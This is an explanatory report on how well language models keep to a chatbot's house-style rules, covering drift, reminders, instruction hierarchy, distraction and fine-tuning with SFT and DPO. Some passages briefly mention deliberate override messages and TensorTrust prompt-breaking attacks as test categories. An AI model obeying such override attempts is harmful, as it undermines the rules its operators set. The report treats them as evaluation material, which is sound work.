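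Rewriting a long list may recover some of the loss. *Instruction Stacking Collapse* (2026) describes a typical failure in which a response to eight instructions broke four of them without any error message. It recommends having a language model rewrite the list once, grouping the rules by category, merging duplicates and adding a note on which rule takes priority when two conflict. How much this helps depends on how capable the answering model is. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* found no selection or arrangement of rules that prevented the decline, so tidying alone is unlikely to help the editors much. Mittal had more success repeating the instruction at the end of the prompt, which in many cases brought compliance back to 90% or more. Periodic reminders apply the same idea to long conversations.

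This suggests that a current model can easily handle the institute's five rules, and that each of the sixth to twentieth rules should be included only if there is a good reason for it.

### Old prompts on new models

Some rules only correct the habits of a model that the institute no longer uses. OpenAI describes GPT-6.2 Astra as more concise by default than earlier models, and tells developers to revisit instructions such as "be concise" when they switch. An instruction that once cut rambling answers to a sensible length may make the new model's answers curt. The GPT-5.5 guide recommends starting over with the smallest prompt that works, because instructions carried over from older prompts can add noise or produce mechanical answers.

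Anthropic similarly warns in its general guide that the guide's long sample instruction against excessive markdown can strip out useful structure on Fable 5.1, which already formats less than earlier models. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5* reports that one short instruction to be brief works as well as a list of every habit to avoid.

Anthropic followed its own advice when it removed more than 80% of the system prompt of Claude Code, its programming assistant, for its newer models. It saw no measurable loss on its coding tests. The old prompt included an instruction to write almost no comments in code. The new instruction is to match the surrounding code, which works in more situations. Anthropic also found that instructions from different places, such as the system prompt and the user's request, often contradicted each other, and that the model needed extra reasoning to resolve the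 conflicts.

A house style can't shrink as far, because much of it is arbitrary. A model can't work out from good judgement alone that this institute cites by author and year. The editors can find out which rules are still needed by deleting one at a time and rerunning their test questions. If the compliance rate for a rule doesn't change when they delete it, they can leave that rule out.

Model makers still use system prompts to control style. Willison found that Anthropic tells Claude, in the system prompt for its consumer apps, to keep answers brief and to avoid the words "genuinely", "honestly" and "straightforward".

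### The em dash

The best-known failure of a style rule involves the em dash, the first item on the institute's list. For a long time ChatGPT kept using em dashes even when users told it not to in their custom instructions, which are saved once and apply to every chat. Engadget's *OpenAI says ChatGPT will listen* reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced in November 2025 that ChatGPT would now follow such instructions. The change came after the release of GPT-5.1, which OpenAI promoted as better at following instructions. According to Gizmodo's *ChatGPT Achieves a New Level of Intelligence*, some users replied to Altman with evidence that ChatGPT was still using em dashes against their instructions. Its default style had not changed, so it also kept using them for anyone who hadn't asked it to stop.

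A rule can have a large effect on a model and still look as if the model ignores it. Suppose a longish reply has 40 places where a dash could go, and the model puts one in each with a probability of 20%. A convenient way to measure how far a rule shifts that probability is in log-odds:

$$\text{log-odds}(p) = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

A probability of 0.2 has log-odds of ln 0.25 = −1.39. Say the rule lowers this by 3, to −4.39. Converting back gives

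$$p = \frac{e^{-4.39}}{1+e^{-4.39}} \approx 0.012$$

or 1.2% per place. The average reply used to contain eight dashes and now contains about half of one, a fall of 94%. But the chance that a reply contains at least one is

$$1-(1-0.012)^{40} \approx 39\%$$

A user who checks five replies has a 92% chance of finding a dash and will probably conclude that the rule does nothing. To reduce the share of replies with a dash to 5%, the rule would have to lower the log-odds by about 5.3.

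The calculation assumes that the places are independent. In practice, a dash early in a reply probably makes later ones more likely. The same average number of dashes per reply would then be concentrated in fewer replies.

The institute is in a better position because its answers are short. With ten places where a dash could appear instead of 40, the same rule leaves a dash in about 12% of answers. The institute's software can search each answer for dashes and request a new answer if it finds one. If the second attempt is independent of the first, both will contain a dash about 1.3% of the time. The true figure will be somewhat higher because some questions are more likely to produce dashes than others, but a third attempt takes little extra computing.

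## Keeping the rules in force through a long conversation

The model behind the institute's chatbot receives the rules with every request, but models often follow early instructions less reliably as the conversation after them gets longer. Researchers call this instruction drift. Because of it, a model that passes the editors' test on single questions may still break the house style at the twentieth question of a conversation.

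### Drift within eight rounds

In *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) measured drift by having two copies of a model talk to each other for eight rounds under different system prompts. One prompt might require every reply to be in French, and the other might require very joyful replies. They then went back to each round, replaced its message with a test question, and had the model answer again. A short program scored each answer, for example by the probability that it was in French.

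In 200 conversations between two copies of Llama-2-chat-70B, each copy gradually stopped following its own system prompt. It also began to follow the other copy's prompt, which it had never seen, presumably by picking up the style of the messages it received. Picking up the other copy's style can't be the only cause of the drift, because the model also drifted when the other copy had an empty system prompt.

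Even among models of that period, some held up much better than others. *MT-Eval* (Kwan, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) tested 11 models on tasks that depended on the first message of a conversation, such as an instruction to start every later response with a word beginning with "c". Llama-2-chat-13B scored 7.5 out of 10 when each question came with the instruction in a single message, but 3.7 when the questions came one after another in a conversation. GPT-4 scored 9.5 and 9.6. General ability did not predict the loss, as the Llama 2 models beat the Vicuna models on single messages but fell behind them in conversation.

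### Falling attention to the prompt

Li and colleagues suspected that drift comes from attention, the mechanism by which a model weighs the preceding tokens when it produces the next one. A model has many attention heads, each with its own set of weights. Within a head, the weights on all the preceding tokens add up to 1, so a longer conversation can leave less for the system prompt. If every token got equal weight, a prompt of $m$ tokens followed by $n$ tokens of conversation would receive a share of

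$$\pi = \frac{m}{m+n}$$

If a model divided its attention equally among all tokens, a 400-token system prompt would receive 44% of it after 500 tokens of conversation and 7% after 5,000. Trained models do not divide attention equally, so these figures are only an illustration.

Li and colleagues measured the share of Llama-2-7B's attention that went to the system prompt. It stayed almost constant while the model wrote a reply and dropped sharply from one turn to the next. If the model attended equally to every token, the share would decline smoothly, whoever was writing. They attribute the pattern to the other speaker's messages, which bring in new material, while the model's own text stays close to what is already in the context. They proved a version of this for a simplified model.

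The evidence that falling attention causes drift is weaker. Li and colleagues plotted attention for one head of the 7B model, but their drift results come from the 70B model. They say they observed only that falling attention and drift occur together.

A stronger test is to raise the attention on the prompt and see whether compliance improves. Their method for doing this, split-softmax, replaces the prompt's share $\pi$ with

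$$\pi' = \pi^k, \qquad 0 \le k \le 1$$

and shrinks the other weights so that the total is still 1. With $k = 0.5$, a share of 7% becomes 26% and a share of 44% becomes 66%, so the method helps most when the prompt has lost most of its share.

Li and colleagues compared split-softmax with two alternatives. One repeats the system prompt before the user's messages. The other, classifier-free guidance, runs the model with and without the system prompt and exaggerates the difference between the two sets of probabilities. All three made the model follow its prompt better but lowered its score on MMLU, a general knowledge exam, so they compared the methods at equal drops in that score. Split-softmax did as well as the others or better overall. Guidance helped most in the first round, and repeating the prompt did best in the later rounds, where drift is worst.

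In *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness*, Mu and colleagues also tried split-softmax, including versions that changed only some of the model's middle layers, but no version improved results much. They used different models, and their benchmarks measure how well a model follows system prompts in general rather than how compliance changes from turn to turn, so this was not an exact replication. Still, the result weakens the case for the method and for falling attention as the main cause of declining compliance. Split-softmax also requires control over the model's internal computations, which vendors of commercial models don't offer.

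### Compliance over fifty turns

The SEQUOR benchmark, by Canaverde and colleagues, goes well beyond eight rounds, with 1,400 conversations of 50 turns each. A simulated user asks about daily activities, and a reply counts as a success only if it follows every rule in force at that turn. The researchers tested ten open-weight models and one commercial model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, which did best. The table shows how far accuracy fell between the first reply and the fiftieth.

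| How the rules arrived | Average of all models | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite |
|---|---|---|
| One rule in the first message | 26% | Up to 12% |
| Three rules in the first message | 38% | 25% |
| One rule at first, two more added later | 63% | 40% |
| Rules added and replaced at random | 27% | 9% |

In another set of conversations, a new rule replaced the old one every five or ten turns. Accuracy returned to its first-turn level each time the rule changed, then declined again, often faster than it had at the start.

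The 63% figure overstates drift, because those conversations begin with one rule and end with three. The institute's situation is closest to the second row, since its system prompt contains all the rules from the start. Even there, Gemini satisfied all three rules in fewer than 60% of its replies at turn 50.

Some of the decline may have occurred because the model no longer had the rule in its input. When a conversation outgrew the model's context window, the maximum length of text it can process, the oldest messages dropped out, possibly along with the rule in the first message. That can't explain the last row, where every active rule was at most 15 turns old. The LLM judge wrongly rejects some compliant replies, but it assessed each reply separately, so its errors should lower the scores at every turn rather than cause a decline.

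Three features of SEQUOR give better reasons to expect smaller losses at the institute. Its rules were in user messages, and models may follow a system prompt for longer, although the benchmark didn't test this. Its filters removed rules that models follow by default, so the remaining rules are harder to follow than "no bullet lists". It also didn't include the strongest commercial models.

More capable models seem to hold out longer. *RoleBreak* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested spoken role-play in conversations of about 22 turns. The smallest Qwen3.5 model, with 2 billion weights, first broke character at turn 6.0 on average, and the 27-billion-weight version at turn 10.4. These figures don't measure drift directly, because the scenarios deliberately put pressure on the role, and because even a model that failed one turn in ten throughout, with no drift, would first fail at around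 turn 10 on average.

### Imitation of earlier replies

The other main explanation is that models imitate their own earlier replies, each of which can work like a sample answer in the prompt. Once the chatbot has used a bullet list, the next request to the model includes that list as an example.

Suppose a reply has a 2% chance of containing a list if the previous reply had none, and a 70% chance if it had one (these numbers are invented). The share of replies with lists rises from 2% in the first reply to about 5% in the fifth, and levels off at just over 6%. The model's attention to the system prompt plays no part in this rise. Most conversations stay free of lists, but a few contain several in a row.

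Kwan and colleagues found signs of both causes. They examined 200 replies from five of the best models in their test, choosing replies that scored much worse in conversation than in response to a single message. In 49.5% of them, the model had failed to follow earlier instructions. In another 48%, it had gone wrong because of errors that had built up earlier in the conversation. These shares don't describe ordinary replies, because the researchers selected the worst cases. An accumulated error can also be a wrong fact rather than a lapse in style.

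SEQUOR's replacements are a better way to separate the explanations. When a new rule arrives at turn 11, the conversation already contains ten replies written without it. Compliance with the new rule still started as high as at turn 1, so imitation isn't the only factor, and a recent instruction can override a long run of contrary examples. Compliance then fell faster than it had under the first rule, which does fit imitation, because the first rule had no contrary replies before it.

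That decline is harder to explain if the model attends equally to every token. With a 20-token rule at the start of a conversation and turns of 500 tokens, the rule's share of the context falls by about half over the second turn, from 3.8% to 2.0%. If the rule arrives after 5,000 tokens, its share falls by only a tenth over the next turn, from 0.40% to 0.36%. Compliance with the late rule should therefore start low and change slowly, which is the opposite of what happened. Real attention can favour recent text, so this counts only against the simplest version of the account.

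The conversations with added rules support the same conclusion. After receiving the third rule, models did worse than in the conversations that began with three, even though they had the same number of rules to follow and two of them were more recent. This may be because their earlier replies didn't follow the later rules, though a model might also have taken a new rule as a replacement for the old one.

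Hong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Role-aware Heuristic Episodic Attention for Conversational LLMs*, tested removing the model's earlier replies from the conversation history. They used Mistral 7B, a small model, on the *MT-Eval* task with a standing instruction, which they kept at the front of the input throughout. The model scored 6.63 out of 10 for following the instruction when all its earlier replies were included, and 7.89 when none were. The replies may have lowered the score because the model imitated them, or because they made the input longer and reduced the model's attention to the instruction.

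Voice assistants for older adults also provide weak evidence that lapses encourage further lapses. In the sessions that *Voice-Based Conversational Agents as AI Care Assistants* (2026) analysed, 455 of 4,338 assistant turns strayed from the assistant's function or limits. These turns came in 214 runs, averaging 2.1 turns each. The average would have been about 1.1 if each turn had strayed independently with the same probability. This effect would produce longer runs, but a few difficult sessions would too, and the study found that a minority of sessions accounted for much of the straying.

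Both mechanisms probably contribute. A direct test would compare a model's next reply after two histories of the same length, one in which every earlier reply follows the rule and one in which some break it. None of these studies ran this test, but the editors could by adding bullet lists to stored conversations.

### Recalling a rule and following it

One experiment seems to contradict this. Ma and Liu (2025), in *Quantifying Laziness, Decoding Suboptimality, and Context Degradation in Large Language Models*, gave models 12 facts or rules at the start of a conversation, such as a project's code name or an order never to reveal a key. Every later user message contained 400 to 800 words of irrelevant or contradictory text. GPT-4o still had all 12 right after 142 turns, when the researchers stopped for lack of time, and a DeepSeek model had all 12 right after 200.

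The task explains much of the difference. At each turn, the model had to summarise the session or answer a question that depended on the 12 items. GPT-4o often restated the items word for word, which put a fresh copy near the end of the context. Imitation helped here because the model could copy from its previous summary. Ma and Liu describe the test as mostly a test of retrieval.

A house style gets no such help, since an answer about rents in small towns doesn't restate the ban on em dashes. A model can also fail to follow a rule that is in its prompt. In another of Ma and Liu's experiments, GPT-4o wrote 326 words when the prompt asked for 1,000. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (Leins, Haase and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which models answered direct questions about an assigned persona consistently but showed less and less of that persona in open conversation.

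To check for drift, the editors therefore have to run the same compliance test on the chatbot's thirtieth answer as on its first. Asking it at turn 30 what its style rules are won't show whether it still follows them.

### Reminders

The simplest remedy is to repeat the rules. In its 2025 prompting guide for GPT-5, OpenAI warns that the model may occasionally follow Markdown instructions in the system prompt less well over a long conversation. OpenAI reports consistent results from repeating the instruction every three to five user messages, but gives no data. *Drift No More?* (2025) describes an example in which the user's messages gradually introduced conflicting requests about style. Llama 3.1 8B exceeded a word limit in its second and third replies, while GPT-4.1 kept to it. When the researchers restated the original rules at the fourth turn, Llama immediately complied again.

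Leins and colleagues ran the most thorough test, with 1,200 conversations of 28 turns each. GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and two smaller open-weight models each played a student with ADHD telling a friend about the school day. After every four turns, four LLM judges rated how strongly the student showed 18 symptoms, on a scale from 0 to 54. Without reminders, the average score fell from 27.5 to 7.6, so drift remains a problem for recent models, at least with personas. The score might also have fallen partly because the conversation gave the student fewer occasions to show symptoms.

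The researchers compared two schedules. The fixed one sent a reminder after turns 8, 16 and 24, or every four student replies, which is close to OpenAI's advice. The other sent one whenever the rating had moved more than about 4.3 points from its starting value. They found no overall advantage for the second schedule, even though it usually sent more reminders. It can react only after the model has drifted, and it requires a judge to monitor every conversation. The institute has little reason to build a judge just to time reminders.

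What the reminder contained made more difference:

| Reminder | Reduction in the rate of decline |
|---|---|
| Two sentences telling the model to remember its persona | 22–27% |
| The complete persona description | 35–38% |
| A new instruction about the behaviours that had drifted | 87% |

For the last kind, a separate model read the recent messages and the ratings, then wrote two to four sentences on what to correct. Leins and colleagues treat this result as exploratory because they tested this kind only with the drift-triggered schedule.

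The institute can get specific corrections more easily, since code can check most of its rules. If the last answer was 170 words long, the software can add a note to the next request that gives the length and repeats the limit. None of these studies tested this with a house style. Replacing a faulty answer before the reader sees it, as with em dashes, is still safer, and it keeps the mistake out of the conversation history, where the model could imitate it.

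Each reminder in this experiment applied to one reply and then disappeared from the context. With the fixed schedule, the rating fell by about 5 points on average over intervals without a reminder and hardly changed over intervals with one. This comparison exaggerates the benefit, because the intervals without a reminder include the steep early decline. Sending five reminders instead of three helped only slightly. Still, five short rules take up little space, so the software could attach them to every request, after the reader's latest message, and leave them out of the stored history.

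### Rebuilding the context

The developer's software resends the earlier conversation with each request, so it can omit, shorten or correct old exchanges. Cutting old text risks removing the rules too.

Hong and colleagues' full system keeps standing instructions in a fixed place at the front and selects earlier exchanges by their relevance to the new question. It raised Mistral 7B's score for following instructions from 5.76 to 8.18 out of 10, but the score fell to 1.95 when they removed the fixed place and relied on relevance alone. An instruction to begin every answer with the letter "o" has little in common with a question about sport, so the selection probably discarded it. The institute can avoid this because its rules are in the system prompt, which the software can always send in full.

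Cutting the history can also make the answers worse. On a benchmark with more than 60 turns, Mistral scored 6.32 out of 10 for answer quality with the full history and 5.03 with only the last five exchanges. Selecting relevant exchanges and compressing some of the old replies raised the score to 7.36 and cut the average response time from 27 seconds to 9. In two-turn conversations, this method made almost no difference to quality.

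Summarising the conversation history is mainly a way to save money. Singh, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *MT-OSC*, had a model condense a conversation four exchanges at a time, which shortened the history by up to 72% in ten-turn chats. On tasks that depend on the first message, accuracy fell from 94.2% to 92.2%, so there was no sign of better compliance. However, the instruction was condensed along with the rest of the conversation, and a system prompt would not be.

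If imitation is an important cause of drift, the institute has a less drastic, though untested, option. Before each request, its software can turn lists in the stored answers into prose and replace any em dashes. The history sent to the model then follows those rules throughout, and the reader can still ask follow-up questions about earlier answers.

### Whether a fine-tuned style drifts less

Training can make a model follow a system prompt for longer. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's paper on the models of that name, describes a method called Ghost Attention. The developers started from conversations with an instruction attached to every user message, then kept it in only the first message for training. The trained model maintained high attention on the system message for a larger part of the conversation. Li and colleagues nevertheless found drift in Llama-2-chat-70B within eight rounds. Leins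 and colleagues report a better result from Abdulhai and colleagues (2025), who reduced persona inconsistency by more than 55% with reinforcement learning over whole conversations.

Both methods train a model to keep to whatever role or instruction it is given. None of these studies tests whether a fine-tuned style drifts less than the same style set by a system prompt.

The two explanations of drift lead to different predictions about fine-tuned models. If the cause is falling attention to the prompt, a fine-tuned style should last, because it doesn't depend on text at the start of the conversation. If the cause is imitation of earlier text in the conversation, a fine-tuned model can drift too. It would probably have fewer lapses of its own to copy, but a user who writes in bullet points and em dashes would still fill the context with them. If the model was trained only on single questions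 and answers, its training would also have included no examples of keeping its style in such a conversation.

The editors can test this on their own chatbot by giving the prompted model and the fine-tuned model the same questions twice, once as the first message and once after a fixed script of 20 exchanges. If the prompted model's compliance fell from 95% to 85% while the fine-tuned model's fell from 93% to 91%, fine-tuning would be the better choice for long conversations. The prompt would still be slightly better for readers who leave after two or three questions.

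## Keeping the rules when users rephrase, contradict or distract

A user's message can also lead a model to break a style rule, even in the first turn of a conversation. Four kinds of pressure are worth testing separately, because a model that follows the rule under one kind can still break it under another.

| Pressure | What a reader might do | What the editors want |
|---|---|---|
| Rewording | Ask about rents in formal English, or in slang | House style both times |
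| Contrary request | Ask for the answer as bullet points, or at greater length | Depends on the rule |
| Distraction | Paste in three newsletters full of lists, then ask a question | House style |
| Deliberate override | Write a message designed to make the model discard its rules | House style |

### Which rules a reader may change

Users often have good reason to ask for something the rules forbid. Someone who asks for 300 words instead of 150 is trying to understand a publication, and refusing makes the chatbot less useful. But a rule against bullet points should hold if the website can't display them. The model can't distinguish firm rules from flexible ones unless the editors specify which are firm.

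In their paper on IH-Challenge, Guo and colleagues define how a model should combine instructions of different rank. Start with $B_0$, the set of all possible answers, and take the roles in order: system, developer, user, tool. If $C_i$ is the set of answers that satisfy the instructions of role $i$, then

$$B_i = \begin{cases} B_{i-1} \cap C_i & \text{if some answer is in both sets} \\ B_{i-1} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

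If a reader asks for French, the model should answer in French within the 150-word limit, but it should ignore a request for 300 words because that conflicts with the limit. If both requests came in one message, a model following the formula literally would ignore both, because no 300-word French answer satisfies the limit. The accompanying text describes a more sensible approach, in which the model ignores only the conflicting request.

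The wording of the house style therefore determines what readers can change. "At most 150 words" rules out every longer answer, while "at most 150 words, or 300 if the reader asks for more detail" allows some. The editors could add a passage like this to the system prompt:

> Readers may ask for another language or for a longer answer, up to 300 words. Keep the other style rules even if a reader asks you to change them. If a reader asks for a list, briefly say that the website can't show one, then answer in prose.

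Developers have to say in words which rule takes priority because all five rules have the same rank. According to *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026), models learn fewer than five levels of priority in training, and these levels are tied to message roles. A developer therefore can't use roles to make the dash ban outrank the word limit.

Models also don't perfectly follow priorities stated in words. Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *Position, Role or Label?*, tagged conflicting instructions with numbers and told open-weight models to follow the one with the lowest number. Qwen3.5-27B did so about 94% of the time and the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B about half the time. The editors should therefore check that the chatbot writes 300 words when a reader asks for that length, and that it still avoids em dashes when a reader asks for them.

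### Rewording

Dong and colleagues built IFEval++ to measure how small changes to a prompt affect compliance. They had a language model write nine variants of each IFEval prompt. Three rephrased the prompt, and three added a compatible requirement, such as a blank line between paragraphs. The other three changed a detail, for example from "at least 400 words" to "around 450". A checking model with the scoring code in its prompt then screened out invalid variants.

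Their measure for one case with $k$ versions is

$$\text{reliable@}k = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if all } k \text{ outputs pass} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The benchmark score is the average over all cases. With $k = 10$ (the original and its nine variants), all 46 models scored well below their ordinary accuracy. GPT-5 had the smallest relative fall, 18.3% (from 95.9 to 78.4), and Qwen3-0.6B had the largest, 61.8% (from 58.0 to 22.2).

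These falls make models look more sensitive to wording than they are, because passing ten tests is harder than passing one even if the wording makes no difference. If GPT-5 had an independent 95.9% chance of passing each version, it would pass all ten in only 66% of cases. It did better than that because its failures were concentrated in certain cases. Dong and colleagues also gave Llama 3.3 70B each original prompt ten times, with random sampling. All ten answers passed in 85.6% of cases, compared with 71.0% for the ten different versions, so the variants did add to the failures.

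Plain rephrasing reduced compliance the least. GPT-5 passed the original and all three rephrasings in 90.4% of cases, but when the three variants each added a requirement, it passed the full set in 86.5%. The second result is the better guide for the institute, because its house style stays fixed in the system prompt while readers reword their questions and add requirements of their own, such as "explain it to a twelve-year-old".

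Models followed some rules much more consistently than others. Six strong models from 2024 and 2025 complied with word-count rules 89.7% of the time on average, but they complied in all ten versions in only 63.3% of cases. For a ban on commas, the figures were 97.9% and 86.6%. The institute can expect its dash ban to behave more like the comma ban, and its word limit to be less reliable.

Dong and colleagues found that a system prompt urging the model to follow instructions brought no improvement, and some prompts that gave the model a persona lowered the ten-version score by up to 8.2%. SFT helped only when the training data was closely related to the test. Training Qwen2.5-7B on Alpaca, a general collection of instructions and answers, slightly lowered its score. Training it on further variants of IFEval prompts, with answers from Llama 3.3 70B that had passed the checks, raised the score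 from 34.8 to more than 45. The researchers removed only exact duplicates of the test prompts, so the training data still contained very similar ones. The gain might be smaller for rules that were not in the training data.

The most effective remedy, which required no training, was to generate several answers to each prompt and count it as a success if at least one passed. With three attempts, Qwen3-4B scored higher than Llama 3.3 70B, the best open-weight model in the study, did with one. The benefit levelled off at about 12 attempts. A developer can do the same only for rules that code can check while the reader waits, but four of the institute's five rules meet that condition.

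### Contrary requests

When a user's request conflicts with the house style, the model needs a way to choose between them. Wallace and colleagues proposed in 2024 that models should learn to rank messages by role, and researchers call this ranking the instruction hierarchy. *IH-Benchmark* (2026) distinguishes the hierarchy, which determines which of two conflicting instructions prevails, from instruction following, which concerns whether a model satisfies a given instruction. A model can be good at satisfying a given instruction but bad at choosing between conflicting ones.

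*Control Illusion* (Geng, Li and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known criticism of how the idea works in practice. The study combined 100 writing tasks with six pairs of contradictory rules about form, such as "at least 10 sentences" and "less than 5 sentences". One rule went in the system message, and the other went in the user message with the task. Testing each pair both ways round gave 1,200 cases. The table shows how often six models from 2024 followed the rule in the system message, and how often they followed a rule when nothing contradicted it.

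| Model | Single rule, no conflict | System rule against a contrary request | The same, with "You must always follow this constraint" |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 90.8% | 47.0% | 63.8% |
| GPT-4o mini | 85.4% | 42.7% | 49.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.2% | 20.3% | 32.6% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 89.9% | 14.2% | 31.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 86.4% | 10.1% | 11.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 80.3% | 6.8% | 10.8% |

Geng and colleagues conclude that separating system and user messages doesn't establish a reliable hierarchy. That is hard to dispute for these models, but not every case is a clear failure. If a system message asks for at least ten sentences and the user then asks for fewer than five, many people would follow the user's request, because nothing marks the first rule as firm. The last column partly supports this reading, since one sentence of emphasis raised every model's score, but emphasis alone was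 nowhere near enough to make the hierarchy reliable.

The models' existing tendencies also affected the outcome. With both rules in the user message and no ranking between them, all six models favored lowercase over capitals and answers of ten or more sentences over short ones. A style rule is therefore harder to enforce when a reader asks for something the model already tends to do. If the institute's model tends to use bullet lists, for example, it will be more likely to break its rules for a reader who asks for a list than for one who asks for capitals.

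Whether the ranking works still depends heavily on the model. Laddha and colleagues tested 14 open-weight models on 1,080 scenarios with incompatible instructions, such as different ways to capitalise the names in a data file. They kept each instruction's wording fixed and varied its position, message role and source label. When a policy at the start of the system message conflicted with later messages, every Qwen 3 and Qwen 3.5 model failed to follow the policy in most cases. The gpt-oss models, which OpenAI trained to rank message roles, followed it in most cases. The two families also differ in other ways, but the pattern suggests that training models to rank message roles makes a large difference.

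Position also had a strong effect within a single message. When a message contained two conflicting instructions, 72% to 95% of the replies that followed one of them followed the first. So if the editors add a rule to the end of the house style without deleting an older one that contradicts it, the model will probably follow the older rule.

Models rarely point out that instructions conflict. Laddha and colleagues searched the replies for phrases that flagged a conflict or hedged about it, and found them in at most 2.92% of replies. In the experiment by Geng and colleagues, the share ranged from 0.1% to 20.3%. A user who asks for a list and doesn't get one will usually get prose with no explanation, so the sample passage above tells the model what to say.

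### Distraction

Conflicts in real products are less clear-cut than contradictory instructions to write ten sentences or five. Mu and colleagues therefore built a benchmark, RealGuardrails, from 14 system prompts based on ones written for assistants on OpenAI's GPT Store and Hugging Face's HuggingChat. They wrote 239 test cases by hand, some in line with the system prompt and some in conflict with it. In one, the system prompt tells an assistant to help only with sales emails, and a user who can't cancel his Apple TV subscription asks it to write to Tim Cook for help. GPT-4o declined and explained its purpose, while Llama 3.1 8B wrote the email.

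Another 504 cases test distraction. Each contains 5, 10 or 20 worked examples of an unrelated task, either translation or role-play, which could lead the model to continue that task. Half the cases put all the examples in one user message. The other half spread them over several turns, so the conversation appears to contain earlier replies from the assistant.

GPT-4o judged the answers and agreed with the researchers on 94% of a sample of 134. When GPT-4o was itself tested, it passed 65.3% of the handwritten cases and 54.6% of the distractor cases, while OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini passed 83.3% and 81.5%. Mu and colleagues suggest that reasoning models may be particularly good at retrieving the relevant instruction from earlier in the context and ignoring the rest.

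In Mu and colleagues' fine-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B, examples spread over several turns generally did more harm than the same material in one message. Adding more examples made the multi-turn cases harder but not the single-message ones. The size of the effect may differ in other models. The result fits the evidence that models imitate their earlier replies, because a series of assistant turns looks like a record of how this assistant answers, while a block of pasted examples comes from the user.

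The institute's chatbot is therefore probably less likely to break the style rules after a message containing three newsletters full of bullet points than after a few earlier answers in which it used bullets itself. The editors should test both situations. For the second, they can write the off-style replies into a stored conversation themselves, as Mu and colleagues did with their examples.

### Direct preference optimization

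In SFT, the model sees only answers to copy. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, also uses answers to avoid. Each training example consists of a system prompt $s$, a conversation $x$, a preferred answer $y^+$ and a rejected answer $y^-$. The method compares the model in training, with weights $\theta$, to a frozen copy of the starting model, with weights $\theta_0$. It first measures how much training has widened the gap between the two answers:

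$$m = \ln\frac{p(y^+ \mid s, x; \theta)}{p(y^+ \mid s, x; \theta_0)} - \ln\frac{p(y^- \mid s, x; \theta)}{p(y^- \mid s, x; \theta_0)}$$

The loss for the pair is then

$$L = -\ln \sigma(\beta m), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

where $\beta$ is a positive number that the developer chooses. Before training, the two models are identical, so $m = 0$ and the loss is ln 2, or 0.69. Suppose training raises the log-probability of the preferred answer by 4 and lowers that of the rejected answer by 16. Then $m = 20$, and with $\beta = 0.1$ the loss falls to 0.13. The closer the loss gets to zero, the less the pair affects the weights. With a larger $\beta$, a smaller gap is enough, which tends to keep the model closer to where it started.

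The loss depends only on the gap between the two changes, so it would also be 0.13 if the preferred answer's log-probability fell by 5 and the rejected answer's fell by 25. DPO can therefore make the preferred answer less probable, as long as the rejected answer's log-probability falls further.

Mu and colleagues used both SFT and DPO to train models to follow system prompts. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet list the rules in 1,850 system prompts and write 18,497 user messages for them. In one prompt, the model plays a duck called Carlos who may answer only in quacks and actions, and in one of the messages, the user orders Carlos to speak English. GPT-4o wrote the answers for SFT. For DPO, the researchers used GPT-4o's answers to some of these messages as the preferred answers. Mistral 7B, a weaker model that broke the rules more often, wrote three alternatives to each, and the worst became the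 rejected answer, which gave 9,968 pairs.

About 20,000 more pairs came from two other collections. In one of these, the rejected answer responds to the same question but follows a different system prompt, which is almost exactly the mistake a developer wants to prevent.

The Llama 3 8B base model, fine-tuned on ordinary SFT data, passed 38.9% of the handwritten cases and 21.2% of the distractor cases. Using the same amount of better data with realistic system prompts instead raised these scores to 46.0% and 24.6%. Adding DPO raised them to 64.9% and 66.7%.

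The researchers also trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which Meta had already tuned for chat. They compared training with two methods that leave the weights unchanged: classifier-free guidance, which exaggerates the system prompt's effect on token probabilities, and self-checking, in which the model revises its first answer to follow the prompt better. The table gives the percentage of tests passed. System-IFEval puts checkable rules in the system message. TensorTrust comes from an online game in which players try to break each other's prompts, and its score also includes legitimate requests that the model should grant.

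| Version of Llama 3.1 8B | Handwritten cases | Distractors | System-IFEval | TensorTrust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 47.3 | 61.9 | 66.2 | 55.5 |
| SFT on the better data | 50.6 | 29.2 | 64.3 | 77.1 |
| DPO alone | 72.0 | 83.3 | 77.0 | 46.9 |
| SFT, then DPO | 66.9 | 81.0 | 83.8 | 78.5 |
| Original with guidance | 57.7 | 78.8 | 77.2 | 61.0 |
| Original with self-checking | 51.5 | 69.8 | 70.4 | 51.5 |

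SFT made the model better at resisting deliberate attacks but halved its score on distractors. The distractor score may have fallen because seven of the eight collections in the SFT data contained only single-turn conversations, which gave the model little practice at keeping to its prompt after a series of misleading turns. DPO alone greatly improved the scores on contrary requests and distractors but lowered the score against attacks. Combining SFT and DPO produced a model that did well on all four tests and beat GPT-4o mini on each. OpenAI had trained GPT-4o mini with the methods of Wallace and colleagues.

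Guidance helped the original model on every test but added little after DPO. It also roughly doubles the computation for each token, because the model runs twice. Self-checking had mixed results.

SFT may help a model more if it has had no training on system messages. In *System Message Generation for User Preferences using Open-Source Models*, Jeong, Cho and colleagues (2025) had language models write suitable system messages for existing training examples, then new answers to match. Training on this data helped Solar 10.7B, which had not learned the system role, more than Gemma 2 9B, whose format has no such role. In conversations, the improvement was greatest in the first three rounds, which is consistent with the weak multi-turn results of SFT in the table.

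### Why rejected answers might help

Mu and colleagues suggest that rejected examples work well here because system prompt rules mostly have clear right and wrong answers. A more specific reason is that the DPO loss depends only on the tokens from the point where the preferred and rejected answers diverge. An answer's log-probability is a sum over its tokens, so any opening words the two answers share contribute equally to both and cancel out of $m$. If the institute's editors replace the only em dash in an answer with a comma, DPO on that pair trains almost entirely on the choice between comma and dash. In SFT, the comma would be one token among perhaps 200, most of which have nothing to do with the rule.

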